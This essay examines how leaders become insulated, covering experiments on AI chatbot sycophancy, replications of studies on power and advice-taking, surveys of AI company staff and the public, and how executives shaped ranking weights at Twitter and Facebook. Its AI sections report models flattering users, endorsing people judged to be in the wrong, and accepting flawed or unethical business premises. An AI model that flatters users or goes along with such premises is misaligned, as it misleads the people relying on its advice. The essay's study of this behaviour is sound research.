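Executives can now get praise from software as well. *AI sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Training that rewards whatever users like can make a chatbot behave much like a person who flatters an executive in the hope of a board seat, even though the chatbot has no such motive.

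Chatbots also let researchers test the effects of flattery experimentally, by giving half of a group a more flattering chatbot. Researchers could not arrange for half of a group of chief executives to be flattered for a year.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how common sycophancy was in 11 AI models. When asked for personal advice, the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are to blame for a dispute, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models told these posters they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

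In one experiment, 804 people read about a dispute and imagined themselves as the person in the wrong. Each then read a reply that either endorsed that person's behaviour or agreed with the forum's verdict. In a second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that Cheng and colleagues had set up to be sycophantic or not. Participants in both experiments then rated how right they had been on a seven-point scale. Sycophantic replies raised the rating by about 2 points in the imagined dispute and 1 point in the real one. They also made people less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% in the imagined dispute and 10% in the real one.

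Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use that chatbot again. In an exploratory analysis, the sycophantic version mentioned the other person less often and said less about that person's point of view, which may be how it changed participants' minds. This is worrying if an executive asks about a decision that will hurt people outside the conversation. But Cheng and colleagues studied personal quarrels, and they measured what participants intended to do, not what they later did.

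*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a broader experiment with a more encouraging result. About 1,500 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30, including how to invest money, forecast a company's earnings, and share money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided without help, after chatting with an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or after chatting with one whose instructions made it more sycophantic. The chatbots ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o (the model whose flattering update OpenAI withdrew in 2025).

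The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. Of the arguments it raised, 62% supported the way the participant already leaned. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the effect, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people further in the direction they already leaned, so that those who leaned opposite ways ended up further apart.

The ordinary chatbot brought the two sides closer together. Without a chatbot, their final choices differed by 1.03 standard deviations. After a chat with the ordinary chatbot, the gap was 0.81, about a fifth smaller. The more sycophantic chatbot drew 77% of its arguments from the participant's own side. With that chatbot, the gap was about 1.00, which was not statistically distinguishable from the gap without a chatbot.

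The ordinary chatbot also made people more accurate on tasks with a right answer, by 0.12 standard deviations. Their confidence rose on these tasks and on tasks that depended on personal values, such as deciding how much to give a stranger. The extra confidence on the value tasks is harder to assess because those tasks had no correct answer. For the same reason, closer agreement on them would not necessarily mean better judgment.

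### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each experiment compared. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that was willing to tell people they were wrong, but they had no group that thought about the conflict without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann did have a group without AI, and their good result comes from comparing it with people who used the ordinary chatbot. When they compared their two chatbots, the more sycophantic one left people closer to their original views. In both studies, then, more sycophancy was worse than less, but only Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether people would be better off without the chatbot.

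The same point explains why the two studies seem to conflict over what users like. Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues preferred a sycophantic chatbot to a critical one. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found extra sycophancy slightly less useful, but they were comparing it with a chatbot that already agreed with them a good deal. People may like some agreement but find more of it unhelpful. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models and found that all of them favoured the user's side, with no upward trend since 2024.

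The effect of flattery also depends on the subject. A chatbot can offer information about investing or probability that its user may not know, and some of that information gets through even when the chatbot slants it. In a quarrel, the chatbot gets only one side of the story and has few independent facts with which to correct the user, so more of what it offers is agreement. A decision to release an AI product resembles both situations. The test results are facts that a chatbot could help interpret, but the argument for release may come entirely from an executive who wants to launch.

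Users can also correct for flattery if they expect it. Suppose the evidence points to sales of 100 units, but a chatbot reports 110 to please an executive who hopes for high sales. An executive who knows about this habit subtracts 10 and gets 100. If a new version adds 25 instead, the same correction gives 115. An executive who expects no flattery accepts the inflated number. Conlon and Schwardmann propose a model like this, and two of their results fit it. A chatbot that was more sycophantic than users were used to helped them less, and the ordinary chatbot was less helpful to people who rarely used AI outside the experiment.

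The boss in Prendergast's model is in a similar position, because he knows how subordinates slant their reports and can partly correct for it. This kind of correction may also explain why flattery from software could do less damage than flattery from people. Many users have heard that chatbots flatter, but a chief executive may not suspect a respected fellow director of flattery.

Neither experiment studied executives, and a three-minute chat about a small payment is very different from months of work on a company's strategy. In a closer test, reported in Harvard Business Review in 2025, more than 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia a month ahead. They then either consulted ChatGPT or talked to their peers, and revised their forecasts. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and made worse forecasts than those who talked to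 peers.

This differs from the Conlon and Schwardmann result partly because the alternative to the chatbot was a conversation with knowledgeable people. A chatbot may be better than no advice but worse than a good colleague. The result is also less general than it sounds, because everyone was forecasting the same share over the same month, and the optimists' forecasts would have been more accurate if that share had risen sharply.

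Flattery may not have been the cause either. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found that language models' forecasts extended recent trends in share prices, although individual share prices tend to reverse. The forecasts were also too optimistic, and their ranges of likely outcomes were too narrow. A chatbot with these faults could make an executive overconfident without flattering them, and making it less agreeable would not fix the faults.

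### When the boss's premise is wrong

Executives ask chatbots for plans as well as opinions, and their instructions may contain a mistake that a subordinate would hesitate to point out. To test how models respond, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, wrote 30 business scenarios and inserted flawed instructions. Some set goals that made no sense, such as treating 100 users in the first month as "broad market adoption" of a global product. Others were impossible, such as moving half of bottle buyers to a new format while keeping all bottle sales. The most serious were unethical, such as meeting a client's deadline by inventing an explanation for a failure.

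Ozturk Birim and colleagues sorted the replies into three kinds: accepting the flawed premise, pointing out the problem but trying to comply anyway, and refusing to continue until the user had dealt with it. Of the four models they tested (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek 3.2, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), some challenged the flawed assumptions, while others tended to go along with them. Companies have since released newer models, so the comparison is a poor guide to which one an executive should use today, but it does show that AI models do not inevitably agree with the boss.

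A reply that mentions a problem and then complies may be the most dangerous for a busy leader. The chatbot has disclosed the problem, but it has also supplied a finished plan. The *Columbia* engineers' slide had a similar weakness, with the crucial caveat at the bottom. The study did not measure whether managers notice such warnings or act on them, which would be useful to test.

In one scenario, test users of an AI companion are becoming emotionally dependent on it. The company's rules forbid features that create dependency, but an investor wants people to use the product as much as possible every day. In another part of the study, the researchers had models identify such conflicts and ask human experts about them. When asked which demand should come first, the expert chose the users' long-term health. Across the scenarios, clearing up these ambiguities led to better recommendations.

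In a real company, the person answering that question might be the executive who promised the investor rapid growth. The chatbot could then produce a careful plan for increasing daily use. Good questions from a model can help a leader who has not noticed a conflict, but they cannot stop a leader who has noticed it from choosing badly.

An executive can check how much of a chatbot's advice is agreement by asking about a launch in two separate conversations, first as someone who favours it and then as someone who wants to delay. Conlon and Schwardmann used this method, sending each model the same problem from users leaning in opposite directions. Models vary their answers anyway, so it would help to repeat each version a few times. Arguments that appear whichever way the executive leans deserve more weight than those that appear only when they support the executive's stated view.

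## Do power and wealth put leaders out of touch?

Power might make leaders worse at understanding other people even when nobody flatters them. *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (Galinsky, Magee and colleagues, 2006) reported four experiments and a correlational study that seemed to show this. Later tests of two of the experiments have mostly failed to find the effect. The evidence that powerful people discount advice is more consistent, though nobody seems to have repeated those studies on a large scale.

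### A letter on the forehead

In the most famous experiment, 57 students wrote about a time when they had power over someone or a time when someone had power over them. Each student then drew a capital E on their own forehead as quickly as possible. Among those who wrote about having power, 33% drew the E so that it read correctly from their own side but backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12% of the other group. Galinsky and colleagues concluded that people who feel powerful are less inclined to consider how things look to others.

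In another of the experiments, 42 students did a similar writing task and then imagined a bad meal at a restaurant that a colleague's friend had recommended. The colleague e-mails the friend that the restaurant was "marvelous, just marvelous". The student knows this is sarcastic, but the friend doesn't. Students rated how sincere the friend would find the message. The average was 4.84 in the low-power group and 3.74 in the high-power group, a difference of 0.77 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. The high-power students seemed to forget that the friend didn't know the meal had been bad.

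Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated the e-mail experiment with 2,969 people, most of them students at 20 American and Canadian institutions and the rest recruited online. They asked the original researchers for materials and advice. The averages were 3.75 in the high-power group and 3.80 in the low-power group, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.10). The effect was no larger among people who wrote more about their experience of power.

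The high-power groups in the two studies gave almost the same rating, while the low-power groups' ratings differed by about a point. So people in the larger study may well have overestimated how much of the sarcasm the friend would notice, whichever memory they had written about.

Size explains much of why a small study can mislead. When two groups each have n people, the standard error of a difference measured in standard deviations is roughly

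√(2/n)

With 21 people in each group, the standard error is about 0.31 standard deviations, and a result must be about twice its standard error to be statistically significant. The original experiment could therefore find a significant result only if the observed difference was at least 0.62, whatever the true effect was. The replication, with nearly 1,500 people in each group, could have detected an effect less than an eighth of that size.

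The letter E has had less thorough testing. In Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, the researchers repeated the task in person and ran versions of it online with American and British participants. The online Americans leaned slightly in the predicted direction and the other samples did not. The overall odds ratio was 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.33. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that power made no difference, and the original percentages give

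(0.33/0.67) ÷ (0.12/0.88) ≈ 3.6

The abstract doesn't specify which group is on top of the ratio. This doesn't matter much, because inverting the ratio gives an interval from 0.75 to 1.82, which also includes 1 and excludes 3.6. An effect much smaller than the original is still possible. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only the failed e-mail study, so anyone who relied on it would miss the tests of the letter E.

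Galinsky and colleagues also reported that people primed with power made more mistakes in reading emotions from faces, a finding that *Many Labs 3* did not retest. But Schmid Mast, Jonas and Hall (2009), in *Give a Person Power and He or She Will Show Interpersonal Sensitivity*, found that people in high-power conditions read others more accurately.

None of these experiments involved real authority. Spending a few minutes remembering a summer job as a lifeguard is very different from running a company for fifteen years, so the failed replications don't show how long-held authority affects people. But they do undermine the popular claim that merely feeling powerful makes people self-centred. If technology leaders misjudge the people their products affect, the more likely causes are who they meet, what information reaches them and what they have at stake.

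### Taking advice

A leader can understand other people perfectly well and still ignore what they recommend. Researchers usually measure this by asking someone to estimate a number, showing them an adviser's estimate, and letting them revise. The weight they give the advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (adviser's estimate − first estimate)

If someone first guesses that a feature will harm 100 people, hears an estimate of 200 from an adviser, and settles on 130, they have given the advice a weight of 30%.

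*The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy*, by See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), reports four studies in which people with more power took less advice, partly because they were more confident in their own judgement. In the first, working professionals rated their own power and confidence, and their coworkers rated how readily they took advice. In the second, participants did an estimation task and reported how powerful they felt. In the other two, the researchers made some participants feel more powerful than others. In the last experiment, participants with more power also gave less accurate final answers.

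In *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking*, Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012) tested whether powerful people listen to experts. Participants with low or neutral power gave more weight to advice from experts than from novices, while those with high power discounted both. High-power participants felt more confident and more competitive with their advisers. When the researchers encouraged them to feel cooperative, high-power participants also gave experts more weight than novices.

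Leaders' failure to distinguish experts from novices could do more harm than their general reluctance to listen. Suppose a leader's own estimate has a variance of 1, an expert's has 0.25 and a novice's has 4, with independent errors, and the leader gives every adviser a weight of 30%.

| Adviser | Best weight | Variance at the best weight | Variance at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 80% | 0.20 | 0.51 |
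| Novice | 20% | 0.80 | 0.85 |

A leader who gives advice the wrong weight loses almost nothing when the adviser is a novice, but when the adviser is an expert, the variance is two and a half times what it could have been. A leader who has mostly dealt with weak advisers might never notice the habit, and might then give the wrong weight to the one engineer who understands a danger.

These results may not apply directly to chief executives, for several reasons. Some of the experiments created a brief feeling of power in a laboratory, as Galinsky and colleagues did, so the failed replications of that work are a reason for caution here too. The survey of professionals avoids this problem because it was about people's real jobs, but it can't show that power makes people ignore advice. Confident people who ignore advice may instead be more likely to win promotion. Senior people also get more advice.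 Someone who weighs their own view equally with those of ten advisers gives each adviser only 9% of the total weight, and all ten may feel ignored.

Leaders may also have good reason to discount what they hear. In Prendergast's model, a boss with yes-men is right to trust their reports less. The participants in the laboratory had no yes-men and may have discounted advice merely because they felt powerful, but an executive who discounts advice might be right to do so.

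Leaders' power may even discourage their teams from offering advice in the first place. In *When Power Makes Others Speechless* (2013), Tost, Gino and Larrick found that leaders who felt more powerful talked more in team discussions. Their teams then saw them as less open, communicated less freely and did worse.

### Wealth and bad behaviour

In *Higher Social Class Predicts Increased Unethical Behavior* (2012), Piff, Stancato and colleagues reported seven studies, all of which linked higher social class to more unethical behaviour. In two of them, observers stood at junctions in the San Francisco Bay Area and graded passing cars by make, age and appearance. Drivers of the most expensive-looking cars more often cut in front of other vehicles (in a study of 274 cars) and failed to stop for a pedestrian (in a study of 152). In a laboratory study, students led to think of themselves as high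 in society took about twice as many sweets from a jar meant for children. In an online dice game that gave every player the same total, people of higher social class were more likely to report a higher one.

Piff and colleagues thought the effect came partly from a more favourable attitude to greed. In one study, lower-class participants behaved much like upper-class ones after thinking about greed's benefits. If they are right, the effect depends partly on beliefs, which a company's culture could strengthen or weaken.

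The psychologist Gregory Francis objected that the results were too consistent. A small study often misses a real effect by chance. If each of seven studies had a 60% probability of a significant result, the probability that all seven would succeed is

0.6⁷ ≈ 0.03

Francis suspected that unsuccessful studies or analyses had gone unreported. Piff and colleagues replied that calculations like Francis's are unreliable when they use the observed results of only a few studies. Francis's argument makes seven successes out of seven weaker evidence than they appear to be, though it doesn't show that the effect is absent.

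Larger studies of related behaviour have mostly found the opposite. *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class on Prosocial Behavior* (Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle, 2015) used eight large datasets from Germany, the United States and other countries. People of higher social class were more likely to give to charity, gave a larger share of their income, volunteered more, and were more trusting and trustworthy in an economic game. However, the same person can be generous and still cheat.

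Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021) tested honesty more directly in *Higher Socioeconomic Status Does Not Predict Decreased Prosocial Behavior in a Field Experiment*. They delivered envelopes containing money and addressed to other people to rich and poor homes in a Dutch city, then counted how many each group returned. Rich households returned more, but the two groups looked about equally honest after the researchers accounted for poor households' greater need for the money.

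The finding about cars has some independent support. Coughenour and colleagues (2020) sent pedestrians across roads in Las Vegas and recorded 461 cars. The odds that a driver yielded fell by about 3% for each extra $1,000 of the car's estimated value. But a car's value is an imperfect measure of its driver's wealth, since many rich people drive modest cars and many people borrow heavily to buy expensive ones.

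The evidence doesn't support a general claim that wealth makes people unethical, and hardly any of it concerns people as rich as a technology founder. Money can still shield leaders from consequences that other people face, even if it doesn't change their character. An executive with a large shareholding doesn't have to worry about losing a job to automation, and can move away from a noisy data centre.

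### The politics of technology entrepreneurs

In *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2019) surveyed more than 600 founders and leaders of American technology companies, along with campaign donors and the general public. The survey was one of the two largest political surveys of the American economic elite at the time. It covered taxes, social issues, trade and regulation, but did not focus on AI.

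The entrepreneurs favoured redistribution and held liberal views on social issues and on international issues such as trade and immigration, but they were much more conservative on regulation, especially of products and labour. Few other wealthy Americans combine these views. A leader who does could sincerely want to help people who lose out, preferably through taxes and public spending, while opposing rules on the product that caused the loss.

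Broockman and colleagues found signs that these views come partly from underlying values. They also surveyed university students and found similar differences between computer science and biology students, before any of them had run a company. If people are suspicious of regulation before they become rich, wealth can't be the whole explanation. The main survey dates from 2017, and some prominent technology leaders have changed their political allegiance since, so it is a poor guide to how entrepreneurs vote now.

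### What staff at an AI company expect

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed its staff and the American public in August 2026. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

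The two groups broadly agreed about what AI could already do. They disagreed about the future, which neither group can check yet. According to a summary of the method on a Korean developers' forum, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the survey asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone would use it that way. The tasks ranged from writing everyday e-mails to making a Nobel-level discovery.

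The survey company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults who had signed up for its online panel, and weighted their answers to match the population. Half answered about 2027 and half about 2030. The 1,334 staff came from every department, and Anthropic did not weight their answers. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. Between 12% and 21% of the public chose "don't know", depending on the question, and the analysis excluded those answers. If the same range applies to the question about Nobel-level discoveries, only about 31% to 34% of all the adults who saw it definitely expected such a discovery by 2030.

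A gap of 52 percentage points is far too large for these differences in method to explain. Public opinion is moving, though. When Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults the same questions in September, the 39% had risen to 44%.

The 91% includes staff in sales, recruitment and accounting, and the few people who decide whether to release a model can make up only a tiny part of the sample. Those decision-makers might hold more extreme or more cautious views than the average employee. Van den Steen's model gives a reason to expect a company's staff to share its leader's beliefs, but it doesn't show what this company's leader believes. Anthropic also notes that the staff's answers are not company plans or forecasts.

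People who work with AI all day have evidence that most of the public lacks. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) were doing six hours of interactive work for every hour an employee worked. The company produced more code per person and closed more sales per salesperson, and individual employees' output rose as they adopted new tools. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% told Anthropic that it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's own staff.

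But people are not always good judges of how much AI helps them. In a survey by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 a year later. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects this is because they had in mind earlier findings that people overestimate these gains. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgement is a reason to check self-reported gains against actual output, as Wilmers and colleagues did.

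Anthropic's staff seem aware of AI's downsides. Among both employees and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in the two groups. Sacher and colleagues also ran the answers through an economic model. The median public respondent's answers implied US economic growth of 5.4% in 2030, and the median employee's implied 17.1%. Even the lower figure is about twice the usual US rate.

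### Concern, enthusiasm and jobs

People can expect AI to become powerful without welcoming it. In June 2026, the non-profit Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults how they felt about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life". It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. A year earlier, the figures were 50%, 10% and 38%.

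Many people choose a middle answer if a survey offers one, which makes both enthusiasm and worry look less common. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys with different questions to see how much the wording affects the result. More people were negative than positive in all of them.

Anthropic's 91% measures what staff expect AI to do, while Pew's 9% measures how the public feels about it, so the two figures don't show that staff are ten times as enthusiastic as the public. An engineer who is sure that AI will make Nobel-level discoveries may also be frightened by it, and some people join AI companies because it frightens them.

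A fairer comparison comes from Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, which put many of the same questions to both groups. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024, and about 1,000 experts whom it found through AI conferences. 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute that publishes an annual review of AI, lists similar gaps on specific subjects:

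| Expect AI to have a positive effect on | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| The economy | 69% | 21% |
| Medical care | 84% | 44% |

The experts were pessimistic about some effects of AI. Among them, 39% thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over 20 years, and 19% thought it would lead to more. Among the public, the figures were 64% and 5%. An expert can believe that AI will improve the work people do while reducing the number of people who do it. Both groups expected AI to harm elections and personal relationships.

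Both groups wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives and worried more that government would regulate too little than too much. So knowing about AI doesn't by itself produce the hostility to regulation that Broockman and colleagues found among entrepreneurs. The experts included academics as well as company employees, and many of them had less to lose from a new rule.

AI experts also differ among themselves. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 63% of the men and 36% of the women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. A leader whose technical advisers are nearly all men may therefore hear more optimism than is typical of the field, even if every adviser is honest.

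The best recent evidence on executives themselves comes from ordinary companies. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 chief executives, finance chiefs and other senior managers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. More than 80% of the firms reported that AI had not affected their employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. In a separate survey, employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

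The executives in this survey were more pessimistic about jobs than the employees, which is the opposite of what we would expect if leaders were out of touch in the sense of overlooking harm. The executives may know about planned cuts that they haven't announced, in which case the employees are the ones missing information. The percentages are small and describe modest changes, and few of the executives run companies that develop AI, so the survey can't establish how an AI company's leaders think about the workers their products replace.

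### Why disagreement is not insulation

A leader who disagrees with the public may know more. Anthropic's employees watch new models improve at close range, and their forecasts could turn out to be right. In that case the public would be out of touch with the technology. But the company's leaders could know what a model can do and still not understand the public's lives, including what it is like to compete with a model for work.

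Selection could also produce a large gap without anyone learning anything on the job. Suppose people who expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 are k times as likely to join an AI company as people who don't, and that nobody changes their mind afterwards. Starting from 39% of the public, a workforce that is 91% believers requires

k = (0.91/0.09) ÷ (0.39/0.61) ≈ 16

A ratio of 16 is high, but not absurd for a company whose purpose is to build powerful AI, since most people who think the technology is a fad never apply. Selection is probably only part of the explanation, because staff who already believe in AI when they join then see evidence that strengthens their belief. Selection is likely to be stronger among founders, who often spent years working on AI when most people doubted it.

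People can agree on every fact and still disagree because their interests differ. A shareholder and a call-centre worker might both expect AI to answer most customer calls by 2030. The shareholder gains from this, and the worker may lose a job. Telling the shareholder more about call centres won't remove the disagreement, though it might lead the shareholder to offer compensation.

A better way to test whether leaders are insulated would be to ask them what other people think and experience, then compare their answers with the truth. An employee who expects a Nobel-level discovery disagrees with most of the public, but is well informed about them if they correctly guess that only 39% expect one too. An employee who guesses 80% is out of touch on this point, even if the discovery happens.

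*Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) asked thousands of candidates for American state legislatures to estimate support for various policies in their own districts. Candidates from both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they really were, often by more than ten percentage points, and Republicans made the larger errors. There is little reason to expect better guesses from the head of a technology company, who, unlike these candidates, doesn't need the votes of the people affected by their decisions.

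There seems to be no comparable survey of technology executives, though one would be easy to run at a company that has already surveyed the public. Anthropic, for example, surveyed 51,993 Americans through the polling company YouGov in late 2025, partly to reach people who don't use AI. Anyone could ask the executives who approve Anthropic's releases to predict the results before seeing them. Executives who predicted them accurately would find it hard to claim later that they hadn't known what the public thought.

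## How does a leader's preference become what a platform optimises?

A social media feed has room for only a fraction of what it could show, so software gives every candidate post a score and puts the highest scores at the top. The score is usually a weighted sum. A model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely a user is to like a post, comment on it or share it. The software then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

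score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

The company's engineers can check the probabilities against what users do, but they can't work out the weights from click data, because how many likes a comment is worth depends on what the company wants.

### How the weights decide

Suppose post A is a holiday photo that a user has a 20% chance of liking and a 1% chance of commenting on. Post B is a political argument that the same user has a 5% chance of liking and a 3% chance of commenting on.

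| Weight of a comment (a like counts 1) | Score of A | Score of B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.21 | 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08 | A |
| 15 | 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35 | 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.50 | B |

The order flips where 0.20 + 0.01w = 0.05 + 0.03w, which gives w = 7.5. The user's tastes are the same above and below that weight. Whoever picks the weight decides whether the feed favours posts that people enjoy or posts that they argue about, and so sets its objective. The choice also affects what people write, since anyone who posts for a living soon notices which posts do well.

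Twitter published the weights of its main ranking model in the spring of 2023. A like counted 0.5 and a reply 13.5, so one reply was worth 27 likes. A user's report of a post counted −369, so a predicted 0.1% chance of a report cancelled out a 74% chance of a like. Someone had to choose the weight for reports, and a different choice would have changed the feeds of millions of people.

Chief executives rarely choose numbers like that themselves. More often they set a goal, such as more comments or more time in the app, and engineers adjust the weights until A/B tests show an increase. This doesn't require yes-men, because the tests can accurately show which version scores better on the leader's measure. A leader can also order a particular result instead of setting a goal.

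### Twitter in February 2023

Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 for $44 billion and ran it himself. Early the next year he worried that too few people were seeing his posts. Engineers found no evidence of bias against his account, according to Platformer's *Elon Musk fires a top Twitter engineer over his declining view count*. At a meeting in February, one of the company's two remaining principal engineers suggested that the public was losing interest in him. Staff showed him internal engagement figures and a Google Trends chart on which his search popularity had fallen from a score of 100 the previous April to 9. Musk reportedly fired the engineer during the conversation.

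Days later, Musk and President Biden both posted in support of the same Super Bowl team. Biden's post got nearly 29 million views and Musk's got 9.1 million. Musk flew back to the Bay Area that night to demand answers. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, which draws on interviews and internal documents, reports that his deputies told engineers they would all lose their jobs if they didn't fix the problem. About 80 people worked on it, and by Monday afternoon they had deployed code that let Musk's posts bypass the usual filters and boosted them by a factor of 1,000. Users who opened the app saw a dozen or more of his posts and replies. The company later lowered the factor but reportedly kept some of the boost.

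A boost of this kind is much cruder than a change of weights. If it multiplies the score, a post with a raw score of 0.001 rises to 1, ahead of both A and B at either weight in the table, even though hardly anyone is predicted to react to it.

On 17 February Musk wrote that media sources had "incorrectly reported that my Tweets were boosted above normal levels". Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly had his own tweets prioritized out of jealousy* reproduces the post. He said that six months of likes and views, relative to his follower count, showed the story was false. He also mentioned a bug that had briefly given replies the same prominence as ordinary posts.

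The bug could explain why people saw so many of Musk's replies, though it should have promoted everybody else's replies too. Platformer's sources were anonymous employees, some of whom plainly disliked working for him. But Musk had joked during the uproar about force-feeding his tweets to Twitter's users, and had promised "adjustments" to the algorithm. The factor of 1,000 is hard for an outsider to confirm without the code that ran that Monday. Engineers probably gave his account some kind of special treatment. The denial doesn't address the firing.

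Musk's original suspicion had some basis. His posts were appearing only about half as often as the ranking rules implied, according to some internal estimates, and it is reasonable for an owner to ask engineers to track down a fault like that. But if engineers will lose their jobs unless a number rises, the quickest fix is to change the software that produces it.

Musk had seen the unwelcome evidence, so he had been warned, but the firing probably made warnings rarer afterwards. One employee told Platformer that staff now asked themselves "what is the least fireable response I can have to this right now?" In Prendergast's model, subordinates shade their reports to earn more, whereas Twitter staff had seen a colleague fired after giving an unwelcome report.

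Musk also got much of his product feedback from replies to his own posts, and employees complained of chasing faults that affected a single person. He owned Twitter and was one of its heaviest users, but the people who reply to him are not representative of its users, and he could easily mistake them for the public.

### Facebook counts comments

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between people over passive reading and watching. Mark Zuckerberg, who founded and runs the company (now Meta), said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. He told investors soon afterwards that showing fewer viral videos had already cut use by about 50 million hours a day.

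Hagey and Horwitz obtained internal documents that list the points behind the new objective for *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (The Wall Street Journal, 2021). A like counted for 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare for 5, and a substantial comment for 30. The weighting is even higher than in the example of posts A and B. As the arithmetic suggests, Facebook's own researchers found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had moved towards attacks because attacks now spread further. One party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative.

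Staff proposed several fixes. Facebook stopped boosting posts about politics and health that it predicted would set off long chains of reshares, but Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend the change to other posts. According to an employee's note of a 2020 meeting, the company wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact" (MSI was the interactions metric). Facebook said publicly that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions. That is true, but the change could still have made them worse.

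The original idea was decent, and it led to some loss of use for the company. The metric was a bad proxy for it, because an angry comment from a stranger can earn as many points as a kind one. At first, the problem was a failure of measurement. After the researchers reported the metric's effects, people disagreed about how much of the metric to give up, and the person who had announced the goal decided.

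### Time spent

Before 2018, Zuckerberg preferred a simpler measure, the time users spent. Trial lawyers produced a 2015 email that set a goal of raising it by 12% during 2016, according to *Zuckerberg testifies in landmark social media addiction trial*. A 2016 email gives Instagram's overall company goal as "teen time spent", The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’* reports. *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a court brief from school districts suing Meta, quotes testimony that Zuckerberg himself was suggesting teen time spent as the top goal for 2017.

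In a deposition that Fortune (2026) reported, Zuckerberg agreed that time spent had been "one of the major engagement goals" until some point in 2017, and said the company had mostly used other metrics since. Lawyers contrasted this with later documents. Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026) describes internal "milestones" for daily Instagram use to rise from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes by 2026. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had also written of a personal "stretch goal" of getting on track to pass TikTok in time spent. Zuckerberg interpreted that as a way of measuring progress against competitors, according to KQ2.

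His distinction between measuring time and aiming for it is partly valid, because a company can forecast use without paying anybody to raise it. But people whose careers depend on Zuckerberg's opinion don't need a formal target if they know which number he watches. In an internal chat quoted in the school districts' brief, a researcher compared Instagram to a drug, blamed "top down directives" for the push to keep people coming back, and said Mosseri "doesn't want to hear it". The exchange shows that one employee thought the subject was unwelcome, but the plaintiffs' lawyers picked it out of a huge number of documents, so it can't show how common that view was.

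An average of 46 minutes also doesn't show how heavily the people the lawsuits were about used the platform. The plaintiff in the Los Angeles trial had used Instagram for as long as 16 hours in a day, according to her lawyer, and a day like that counts as a success when the goal is to raise average time.

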